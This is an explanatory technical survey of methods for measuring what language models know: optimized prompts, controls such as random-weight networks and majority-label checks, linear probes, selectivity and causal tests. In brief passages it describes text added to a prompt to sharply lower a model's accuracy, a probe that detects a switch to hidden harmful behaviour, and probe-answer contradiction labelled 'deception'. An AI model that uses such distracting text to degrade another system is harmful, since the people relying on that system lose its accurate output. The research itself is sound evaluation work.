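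### How much of the gain is knowledge

On LAMA, BERT scores 31.1% with hand-written prompts, 34.1% with LPAQA, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt. At face value, these scores mean that BERT knows about one and a half times as many facts as the hand-written prompts had shown. *Learning How to Ask* (2021), which used a similar method that learns a mixture of soft prompts for each relation, also concluded that earlier work had underestimated what language models know.

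Zhong and colleagues measured how well simple programs could do on the same test without a language model. The training and test facts did not overlap, so learning where Dante was born should not help with John Donne's birthplace. But a program that always gives the most common training answer for each relation gets 17.3% right. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers, gets 24.6%. It learns that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It gets about 60% on the two relations in these examples, membership and manufacturer.

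This shows that the training facts contain usable patterns, but not that a prompt can pick them up. To test that, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and optimized prompts for the resulting network, which contains no factual knowledge. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% using the real BERT on the same slightly reduced test set. Nearly all of the correct answers from the random network came from always giving the most common answer.

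Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 wouldn't give the share of facts that BERT knows, because BERT may well know some of the facts that a default answer also gets right by luck. The control is more informative when each relation is considered separately. In this table, a fact is "hard" if three models fitted only to the training facts all got it wrong. These were the Naive Bayes classifier and two copies of BERT trained in full, one after resetting all its parameters and the other after resetting only its word vectors.

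| Relation | Hand-written | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random network | Hand-written, hard facts | OptiPrompt, hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played in a team | 0.5% | 44.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Religion | 0.6% | 76.5% | 53.7% | 1.4% | 53.0% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% | 3.0% | 50.7% |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0% | 47.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Capital of | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 56.9% |

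The first two rows have similar numbers in the first two columns but differ on the hard facts. For positions, the optimized prompt does little more than make BERT answer "midfielder", and it gets 4.3% of the hard facts. For religion, it gets more than half of the hard facts, almost all of which the hand-written prompt misses. BERT seems to know a good deal about people's religions that the hand-written prompt fails to bring out.

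Over all relations, the split looks like this:

| Facts | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. After weighting by the number of facts in each group, roughly two thirds of its improvement comes from the easy facts, whose answers could have been learned from the training data. AutoPrompt gains 26.7 and 2.4 points, so an even larger share of its improvement comes from easy facts.

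The split is only rough. BERT knows some of the easy facts, or can guess them from the name without any training. Every method got "BMW E9 is produced by BMW" right, for example. Zhong and colleagues also concede that a better classifier might predict some of the hard facts from the training data. The split still supports the claim that OptiPrompt brings out some additional knowledge, though much less than 17.5 points' worth.

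The random network also helps with comparisons between models. BERT's larger version scored 52.7% with OptiPrompt, against 50.8% for the smaller one. The larger network's randomized version scored slightly lower than the smaller one's (19.3% against 19.9%), so the gain probably doesn't come from being better at absorbing patterns from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues therefore suggest that the larger model stores 1% or 2% more of the facts.

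### When the search fails

For "capital of", where the model has to name the country a capital belongs to, OptiPrompt started from the hand-written prompt's word vectors, and gradient descent lowered accuracy on the test facts from 73.8% to 56.7%. A researcher who saw only the optimized score would conclude that BERT did not know roughly 100 of the 233 facts, though it could state many of them when given the hand-written prompt. An easy safeguard is to keep the starting prompt among the candidates and choose between them on the development facts.

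Optimized prompts can also fail to retrieve individual facts. BERT predicts "Europe" as the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, when given LPAQA's prompt, but "Antarctica" when given AutoPrompt's or OptiPrompt's. Antarctica is the correct answer for 72% of the items in that relation. Some failures cannot be fixed without changing how the prompt names the subject. Cao and colleagues found that BERT completes "The capital of the U.S. is" with "Washington", but with "Chicago" when "America" replaces "the U.S."

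Even a capable recent model can score poorly because of irrelevant text in its prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran its search algorithm in reverse to find additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. A few remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. When a prompt search fails to elicit a fact, the failure may therefore reflect only the search's starting point or budget. It is evidence that the model lacks the fact only if the same search has succeeded on comparable facts the model is known to have.

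### Evolving prompts as text

Evolutionary search uses only scores and usually produces readable text. Most later work builds on *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to generate new prompts from existing ones. Applied to capitals, its genetic algorithm would run as follows.

1. **Population.** Collect some prompts written by people and some written by a language model, and score each on a development set.
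2. **Selection.** Draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. If three prompts score 60%, 50% and 40%, their chances on each draw are 40%, 33% and 27%.
3. **Crossover.** Have the language model combine the parents. "Name the capital city of this country" and "Answer the geography question in one word" might become "Name this country's capital in one word".
4. **Mutation.** Have it alter the result, perhaps to "Name this country's seat of government in one word".
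5. **Update.** After producing as many new prompts as there were old ones, score them, pool old and new, and keep the better half.

After a set number of rounds, the researcher tests the best prompt on other facts. Someone should read the prompt before that test, because a mutation can change the question. The one in step 4 did, since the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam but its government sits in The Hague.

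Guo and colleagues also tried differential evolution, an algorithm that alters only the parts where two prompts differ, on the theory that whatever good prompts share is worth keeping. On seven text-classification tasks, the model Alpaca-7b averaged 71.1% with hand-written instructions, 76.3% with the genetic algorithm and 77.1% with differential evolution. The largest gain was in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the hand-written instruction scored 49.8%, no better than chance, and the best evolved prompt scored 75.6%.

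GEPA revises prompts by diagnosing their failures instead of varying them blindly. It runs a prompt on a few training questions and gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning, the score and any written feedback such as an error message. The language model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same questions, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

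GEPA also differs in how it picks the next prompt to improve. It keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation question, drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every question, and picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on many questions. A mediocre prompt that alone gets Australia right can therefore still be picked, and the instruction that helped it may be carried into a better prompt. With the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts on four tasks, compared with 6.1 for always improving the prompt with the best average, a method that tends to get stuck.

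Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's overall score from 45.2% to 54.9% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0% to 65.2%. On Qwen3 it used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task, mostly to score candidate prompts on the validation set. The tasks include mathematics, following instructions and answering questions using retrieved documents, so these gains are weak evidence about what facts the models have stored.

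*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) introduces PromptQuine, the most restricted of these methods, which can only delete tokens. It starts from a prompt with one or more worked examples, makes copies with one to four random tokens missing, and keeps the copies that perform best. The resulting prompts are often ungrammatical. In a pilot study with a simpler deletion search, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" scored 86.7% on arithmetic problems, compared with 81.5% for the full sentence it came from. On six classification tasks, PromptQuine raised Llama 3 8B's score from 69.6% to 77.5% with one worked example and from 72.0% to 81.3% with four.

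Deletion is attractive for measuring knowledge because, unlike the other methods, it cannot add new words to the prompt. If the worked examples concern Peru and Kenya, deleting words will not put "Paris" into the prompt. The search can still bias the model toward certain answers, because it determines which example answers remain. When Wang and colleagues removed the remaining answer words from the pruned prompts, accuracy fell slightly on average. Accuracy after pruning also varied with the template, from 60.8% to 75.1% on one task across three templates that differed only in small details such as separators and signal words.

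### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A method like GEPA might be used to optimize a prompt for questions about capitals. If the model answers "Sydney" for Australia and the feedback gives the right answer, the rewritten prompt may include "The capital of Australia is Canberra". That does no harm as long as Australia is not in the test set. But the language model that rewrites the prompt may generalize and write "The capital is often not the largest city". With that hint, a model that gives Istanbul and Ankara similar probability as the capital of Turkey will choose Ankara. The model must already have had some knowledge of Ankara, which the prompt elicited, but part of the answer came from the hint.

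Real evolved prompts contain both kinds of material. A GEPA prompt for writing search queries gives general advice and illustrates it with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", evidently left over from a training question. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately added outside knowledge. They had GPT-4o write programs for an AMD chip and, whenever a program failed, added passages from the technical manuals to the feedback. GPT-4o's programs originally used an average of 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. With a single evolved prompt and no access to the manuals, they used 26.9%.

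In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) studied how the content of such prompts changes over time. They ran a simplified GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 on two benchmarks, one of computer-checked algebra proofs and one of graduate-level science questions. The prompts roughly doubled in length. Early versions specified what to do, while later ones explained how to do it and accumulated subject knowledge. The algebra prompt eventually recommended Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored, and science prompts mentioned counting loops in quantum field theory.

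The final algebra prompt goes beyond general advice by giving a seven-step proof strategy for one type of problem, including the polynomial $X^3-2$ and the prime number to use with it. It also includes a specific named theorem with a model response. Pandey and colleagues do not report using separate problems for the search and the final scores, so the rise from 91.7% to 100% may partly reflect familiarity with the test problems.

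Whether the mention of Eisenstein's criterion means that the prompt supplied knowledge depends on who wrote the prompt. DeepSeek both rewrote the prompt and answered the problems, so any mathematics in the prompt came either from DeepSeek or from the problems and error messages it was given. For DeepSeek, then, the prompt looks more like a model's notes for itself, and the mention is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek knew of the criterion. But when Pandey and colleagues gave the same prompt to other models, it was outside help. Guo and colleagues' set-up has this problem from the start, because GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts for Alpaca-7b, a much weaker model.

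A method that supplies knowledge on purpose shows how large the effect can get. In *Beyond Elicitation*, Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to analyze a smaller model's mistakes, identify the missing facts and write them into the prompt. On questions about medical codes, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 28.3% to 51.7%. With the standard versions of four ordinary prompt optimizers, it scored between 28.3% and 35.0%. An auditor who used the prompt with the added facts would credit Llama with nearly twice as much knowledge of medical codes as it showed unaided.

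Two details make these figures hard to generalize to other settings. Xu, Zhang and Liu chose training questions that were similar to the test questions, so facts written for the training questions were more likely to answer the test questions too. The added facts were also not all true. Another language model and human reviewers rated 92.5% of them as correct. One version of a dentistry prompt put a root-canal sealer in the wrong chemical family, and a later version corrected the error. A prompt like this can therefore make a model state falsehoods it otherwise would not.

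### What newer models have shown

The experiments with random networks date from 2021 and concern models with at most 330 million parameters. For larger models, the best evidence comes from a different kind of control. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, searched for a separate prompt for every single fact. Their algorithm starts from an ordinary question and uses gradients to make the known correct answer more probable, which sounds like an invitation to cheat. To prevent this, the quantity it minimizes has three parts:

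$$\Phi(x) = L(x,a) + \lambda_1 R(x,q) + \lambda_2\,\delta(x)$$

$L$ is low when the model gives the answer $a$. $R$ measures the distance between the model's internal representations of the new prompt $x$ and the original question $q$, and so penalizes changes in meaning. $\delta$ penalizes vectors that are far from any real token, so that the result can be converted back into text.

On one set of facts, Llama 2 7B got 34.4% right with a single wording. The score rose to 54.8% when a fact counted as known if any available paraphrase worked, and to 71.4% with the prompt search. Yin and colleagues repeated the tests on false facts, where the search should also have succeeded if it could make the model give any answer. It drew out the false answer for 3.4% of one set, compared with 3.3% for paraphrases alone, and for 0% of a set of invented biological facts.

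This is better evidence than most optimized prompts come with, although the control is somewhat lenient. Many of the false facts contradict something Llama 2 has learned, and it may be easier to push a model into an answer on a subject it has learned nothing about. The gain from searching is also smaller than it first appears, because paraphrases combined with worked examples reached 67.0%, within five points of the search, and matched it on another model, Vicuna. The control was most informative about simply asking Llama 2 whether statements were true, which involves no search. When Yin and colleagues did this, the model accepted 30.5% of the invented biological facts.

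In Xu, Zhang and Liu's tests, ordinary prompt optimizers barely helped Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Averaged over 15 tasks in medicine, law and finance, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.4. By comparison, BERT had gained 17.5 points on LAMA. Newer models follow instructions, and every question in these tests came with a clear description of the task, so there were probably few failures like "Danish" for the optimizers to fix. If optimizers generally help current models this little on factual questions, a large gain is a reason to check what the optimized prompt contains.

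### Controls for an optimized prompt

The first control for a soft prompt or an AutoPrompt-style string is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, where any success comes from the labelled facts. But a score of zero does not show that the method avoids learning answers from those facts. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, presumably because the search is harder there. On the real BERT, it still found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for positions held, a string of odd words including "consecrated", produced "bishop" for every test item. This happened even though AutoPrompt had filtered out prompts that contained correct answers or proper nouns.

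That is why the *majority-label check* is worth running separately. The researcher compares how often the model predicts each answer with how often that answer is correct, and reports accuracy on the facts whose answer is not the most common one. Readable prompts need the check too. For positions held, LPAQA only inserted the word "a" into the hand-written prompt, and "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9% of BERT's answers, although it was correct for only 27.3% of the facts. Leaving out the subject, as with direct queries, also shows which answers the prompt favours. Youssef and colleagues describe a method that trains the prompt to make all candidate answers equally probable when there is no subject.

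The facts also need to be split by entity. Even if no subject-object pair appears in both sets, the Chevrolet Impala in the training set can reveal the maker of other Chevrolets in the test set. The strictest version tests only facts whose answers never appear as answers in training. Capitals nearly meet this condition already, because each capital belongs to one country. On both capital relations, OptiPrompt scored 0.0% with the random network, so its successes with the real BERT are hard to attribute to the training facts. Some questions still contain their answers, as in "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo", and those facts should be removed.

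To test whether an evolved prompt in plain English is supplying facts, researchers need a model that can follow instructions but lacks those facts. A network with random weights won't work, because it can't process English. An older model might work if the facts are recent, and invented facts work with any model. Researchers can also add or remove facts by further training. If the prompt raises accuracy on facts that the model can't have learned, the prompt is supplying them. Another check is to delete every sentence in the prompt that makes a claim about the subject matter and score what remains.

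Testing the prompt on a second model is less conclusive when it is uncertain what that model knows. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B gained 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, about three quarters of the gain from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Pandey and colleagues concluded that their prompts did not transfer reliably to GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But all their scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests they tested on 36 questions, and in the three cases where they note that a hand-written prompt beat the evolved one on GLM or Claude, the difference was a single question. Transfer is also ambiguous because either a clearer description of the task or a list of facts would help a second model.

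The last control is to give every method in the comparison the same labelled facts and a similar amount of searching. Trying many prompts can inflate the best score by chance. If 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers its own random sample of 200 facts, the best will appear to score about 59%. The inflation is smaller when all the prompts answer the same 200 facts, but only a fresh test set removes it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes such overfitting as prevalent when labelled examples are scarce.

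Comparisons between prompts and probes rarely meet this standard. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 labelled questions but did not train the prompts they used to sample answers. They revised the wording until the models reliably named the right type of thing, and saw no meaningful differences between versions after that. They acknowledge that a carefully crafted instruction might do significantly better. A fairer comparison would use the same questions to optimize the instruction that asks the model whether an answer is correct.

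## Training a linear probe and checking what it reads

A linear probe also learns from labelled facts, so it needs controls just as an optimized prompt does. A probe doesn't change the model's input, so it can't give the model a hint. But it may score well by picking up something in the internal states other than knowledge of the fact, such as how familiar the question is.

### From labelled answers to a probe

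The steps below mostly follow Gekhman and colleagues, with capitals in place of their questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels.

1. **Collect right and wrong answers.** Ask the model about many countries and keep those it gets right with greedy decoding. Each gives one right example, such as "What is the capital of Peru? Lima". For the wrong example, sample more answers to the same question, with a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, and pick a wrong one, such as "Cusco".
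2. **Keep entities apart.** Put everything about Peru and Lima either in the training set or in the test set. For marriages, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question.
3. **Record the states.** Format the input as if the model had written the answer, run the model once, and save the vector at the answer's last token for every layer. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses nearly the same recipe, also rescales each entry of the vector to a common range. The rescaling should rely on the training data only.
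4. **Fit the weights** by regularized logistic regression, explained below.
5. **Choose the layer.** Fit one probe per layer, keep the one that does best on a separate development set, and run it once on the test set. If data are scarce, researchers often divide the questions into, say, five folds and test on each fold after training on the other four. The choice of layer then has to happen inside the four training folds, because picking the layer with the best test score would make the test part of the training.

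For a state $h$, the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If $w\cdot h+b$ is 2 for "Lima", then $p$ is 0.88 and the example adds only 0.13 to the sum. If it is also 2 for "Cusco", that example adds 2.13. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit coincidences in the training data.

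On BERT's smaller version, $w$ has 768 entries, so with the bias the probe has 769 fitted parameters, compared with 3,840 for a soft prompt of five vectors. The probe is also more limited because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers that BERT has already computed, whereas a soft prompt changes the whole computation. The count of 769 is for a yes-or-no question. A probe that had to pick the right capital out of 200 would need a weight vector and a bias for each one, or 153,800 parameters.

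The choice of training answers in step 1 also affects what the probe learns. If the wrong answers were invented, such as "Reykjavik" for Peru, the model would assign most of them very low probability, and the probe could learn to recognize unlikely answers. If the researcher used all the model's answers, most of the wrong ones would come from questions it can't answer, and the probe could learn to recognize those questions. Gekhman and colleagues designed their recipe to avoid both problems but didn't test whether it does. The recipe may not fully avoid the first, because every right answer in their training set is the model's preferred answer and every wrong one is an alternative. But their probe ranked first some correct answers that the model had never produced in 1,000 attempts, so it can't be measuring only how likely an answer is. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that the way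 researchers obtain and mark answers can substantially change how well probes work.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in probes that identify parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 45 labels such as "singular noun". For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

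| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units, a small neural network, beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels, but it learns random labels almost as well, so we can infer little about ELMo from its high accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

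This control works only if the same words occur in training and testing, because no probe can predict random labels for items it wasn't trained on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) had this problem with short word sequences. Its control probes did worse than a constant guess, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. The same would happen if a researcher gave each country a random label and then tested the probe on new countries.

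For facts, the random labels should therefore belong to something that recurs, such as record companies. Columbia Records, for example, is the right answer for many musicians. The researcher could randomly mark each company as right or wrong for all musicians, train the probe on some musicians and test it on others. A high score would show that the probe can easily learn how each company is marked, regardless of the musician. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position, because its probes could have predicted success from a state's position in the chain of reasoning. Shuffling the true labels among states at the same position lowered the AUC by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so the original probes must have picked up more than position.

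*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the internal states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorizes takes more bits to describe, so this measure penalizes memorization directly.

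Comparing layers can also help show what a probe reads. A probe that seems to decode the sum of two numbers might be reading the numbers and adding them itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe doing its own addition should succeed wherever the two numbers are decodable. In its experiments, the probes predicted the correct sum accurately only in deeper layers, which suggests the model had done the addition.

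### Surface form and question difficulty

A probe can also succeed by reading properties of the text unrelated to what the model knows. The standard check is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same split. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent* for probes that predict what a user's request requires, such as whether it needs outside information or changes something in the world. On ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got 94.0% right and the text-only classifiers got 83% to 86%, so the wording alone explains most of the probe's success. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the classifiers to between 36% and 39%. The probe evidently reads more than the wording, but misleading wording still lowers its accuracy.

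Text-only baselines can be hard to beat on questions of fact. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes that predicted whether a model's answer would be correct scored only 2.4 points above the strongest baseline overall and 2.5 points below it on obscure facts. Both differences are within the variation between folds. Villuri and colleagues found that surface features of the answers could reproduce the advantage published studies had reported for probes.

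Probes may also measure the model's uncertainty. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on states recorded after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. These probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, and their scores correlated strongly with whether the model would reply "I don't know". They can't have been checking the answer, since it didn't exist yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that internal states predict a question's difficulty for people better than they predict the model's own success rate. The correlations between predicted and actual values were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

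Ranking several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, keeps question difficulty from affecting the result, but it doesn't remove surface cues. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe preferred the correct answer in 74% of 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A classifier that only counted words in the same stretch of text did so in 75%. A convincing result therefore needs both the ranking and a text-only baseline that ranks the same answers.

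### Changing a nuisance and leaving the target alone

A probe can have a perfect AUC and still partly measure something other than correctness. Suppose $T$ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and $N$ is 1 for famous cities and 0 for others. A probe that computes $T+0.5N$ gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.5. Its AUC is 1, even though fame changes the score by half as much as correctness does.

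Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested how often such mixtures occur by editing texts so that a nuisance changed and the target stayed the same. For example, one set of probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. The edits swapped names, pronouns and other gendered words but left the occupation alone. Two language models checked the edits, and Klein used only those that both accepted. The measure of sensitivity is

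$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{average change in score after the nuisance edit}}{\text{difference in average score between the two target classes}}$$

If surgeons score 3 on average, nurses score −2, and changing "she" to "he" raises the score by 1, the sensitivity is that change divided by the gap of 5 between the two averages, or 0.2. In the training data, the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest sensitivity among only those probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

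| Target | Nuisance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative or positive review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative or positive review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms usually had little effect, with medians of 0.01 to 0.06. Two equally accurate probes for occupation could differ more than fourfold in how much they relied on gender. Choosing the more accurate probe wouldn't reliably avoid the problem, because the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity among the competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

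The main cause was the training data. The probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation, even though only negation has a natural connection with negative reviews. When Klein trained on data where the target and nuisance were uncorrelated, most of the consistent shift disappeared, although some remained for restaurant reviews. Another remedy is to remove the nuisance's direction from the internal states before training. For occupation in Qwen, this lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

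Klein's test is easy to apply to factual correctness, though Klein didn't study it. A researcher who suspects that a probe scores famous cities higher can replace "Lyon" with "Vichy" as the proposed capital of France. Both are wrong, so the score should barely change. The training set should also include enough wrong answers that are more famous than the right ones, such as Istanbul for Turkey and Sydney for Australia. Passing the test shows only that fame isn't affecting the score, and the checks can be unreliable, since agreement between Klein's two judges was only poor to moderate.

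### Floors, ceilings and headroom

How good a probe's score is depends on what simpler information could achieve and on how much anyone could predict from the full input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the first the *floor*, the second the *ceiling* and the gap between them the *headroom*. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

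Garg first tested this on small models that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies. Garg had generated the data, so the exact floors and ceilings were available. A probe for the total weight of the evidence explained 64% of the variance on familiar data but only 40% on data with more random error. The noisier data contained less information, but the model represented about the same share of it. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 78%, of the range between floor and ceiling on the familiar data, and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), or 82%, on the noisier data.

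Garg then computed floors for published language-model probes, mostly from short sequences of letters or words in the input. Two rows below concern Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. The floor for those rows uses who placed each disc but ignores the flips.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
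|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Othello discs as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello discs as the current player's or the opponent's | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little headroom to tell |

The result for truth is encouraging for work on factual knowledge, but it depends on the test. When the probe was trained and tested on statements that one number is larger than another, the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, because the wording of the numbers was enough to predict the answer. Only the transfer to translations, where that wording didn't help, left room for a probe to score clearly above the floor. Tests on new topics are therefore more informative than tests on new items of the same type.

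Choosing a floor takes judgement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a network has learned a representation only if no function as simple as the probe could get the same information straight from the input. They point out that word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map of relationships such as country and capital. A floor based only on spelling would miss this and make a probe look too good, so Garg recommends reporting several floors, from weak to strong.

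The ceiling is harder to set for facts. Garg used 1 for the language-model probes, which makes sense for capitals, since someone with perfect knowledge could label every statement correctly. But with that ceiling, a low share of the headroom may mean either that the model never learned the facts or that the probe couldn't read them.

### Whether the model uses the information

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe decodes. Showing that requires an intervention, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three that build on a trained probe.

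*Amnesic probing* removes the probe's direction from the state:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For example, if $h=(2,1)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$, then $h\cdot w$ is 2 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 1, so $\tilde h=(0.8,-0.6)$ and the probe's weighted sum is now zero. If the model stops answering "Paris", the removed direction probably mattered, but if it still answers "Paris", it may have another copy of the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't show whether information is necessary. The next step is to train a new probe on the altered states. If that probe still succeeds, the removal was incomplete.

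In *activation patching*, the researcher takes the part of the state along the probe's direction from a run with a right answer and inserts it into a run with a wrong one. If the model's verdict shifts towards "correct", that part of the state was enough to change it. In *steering*, the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the state and looks for the same shift. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

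A good causal test should also show that the effect is specific to the fact. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compared interventions on a fact when the answer depended on that fact and when it didn't. After subtracting the effect of control interventions, the change in the answer was larger when the answer depended on the fact, by 13 to 17 logits for Gemma 2 9B and 36 to 52 logits for Qwen3 14B. An intervention that only damaged the model would presumably disrupt both cases about equally.

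A probe can detect a behaviour by reading a by-product of it, so a detector doesn't require evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected when a model had switched to a hidden harmful behaviour, with an AUC above 0.99. But a claim that the model relies on a stored fact to answer needs a causal test, which Choo and colleagues acknowledge they did not run.

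### When a probe finds nothing

Barez and colleagues list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy can't support. One reason is that the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't decode. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe for black and white discs did worse than the floor, while a nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom. With discs relabelled as the current player's or the opponent's, a linear probe reached 0.99. The model had represented the board linearly, but relative to the current player.

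The information may also be at another token or layer, as Zahedi and colleagues' experiment with Russia and Japan showed. A researcher should therefore test several tokens and all layers before reporting a failure.

Finally, the model may compute the information only under a different prompt. One can test this by running the model with an optimized prompt and training a new probe on the resulting states, rather than reusing the old one, because a probe's direction can depend on the prompt wording used in its training.

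A negative probe result, like a failed prompt search, is more informative if the same probe succeeds on comparable facts that the model outputs correctly when asked.

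## Finding out why a probe and an answer disagree

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia while a probe on its internal states picks Canberra, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows the answer and withholds it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They looked at how confident the probe and the model's answer each were when they disagreed, and distinguished three situations:

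- *Confabulation*: the model is confident in a wrong answer, while the probe is unsure. The probe may come out slightly ahead just because its confidence matches its accuracy better.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions, and the model's answers do better on others.
- *Confident contradiction*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues call this "deception", following earlier work, but make no claim that the models intend anything.

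Every question had two possible answers, and the probes learned from each test's own training questions.

| Test | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false statements) | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
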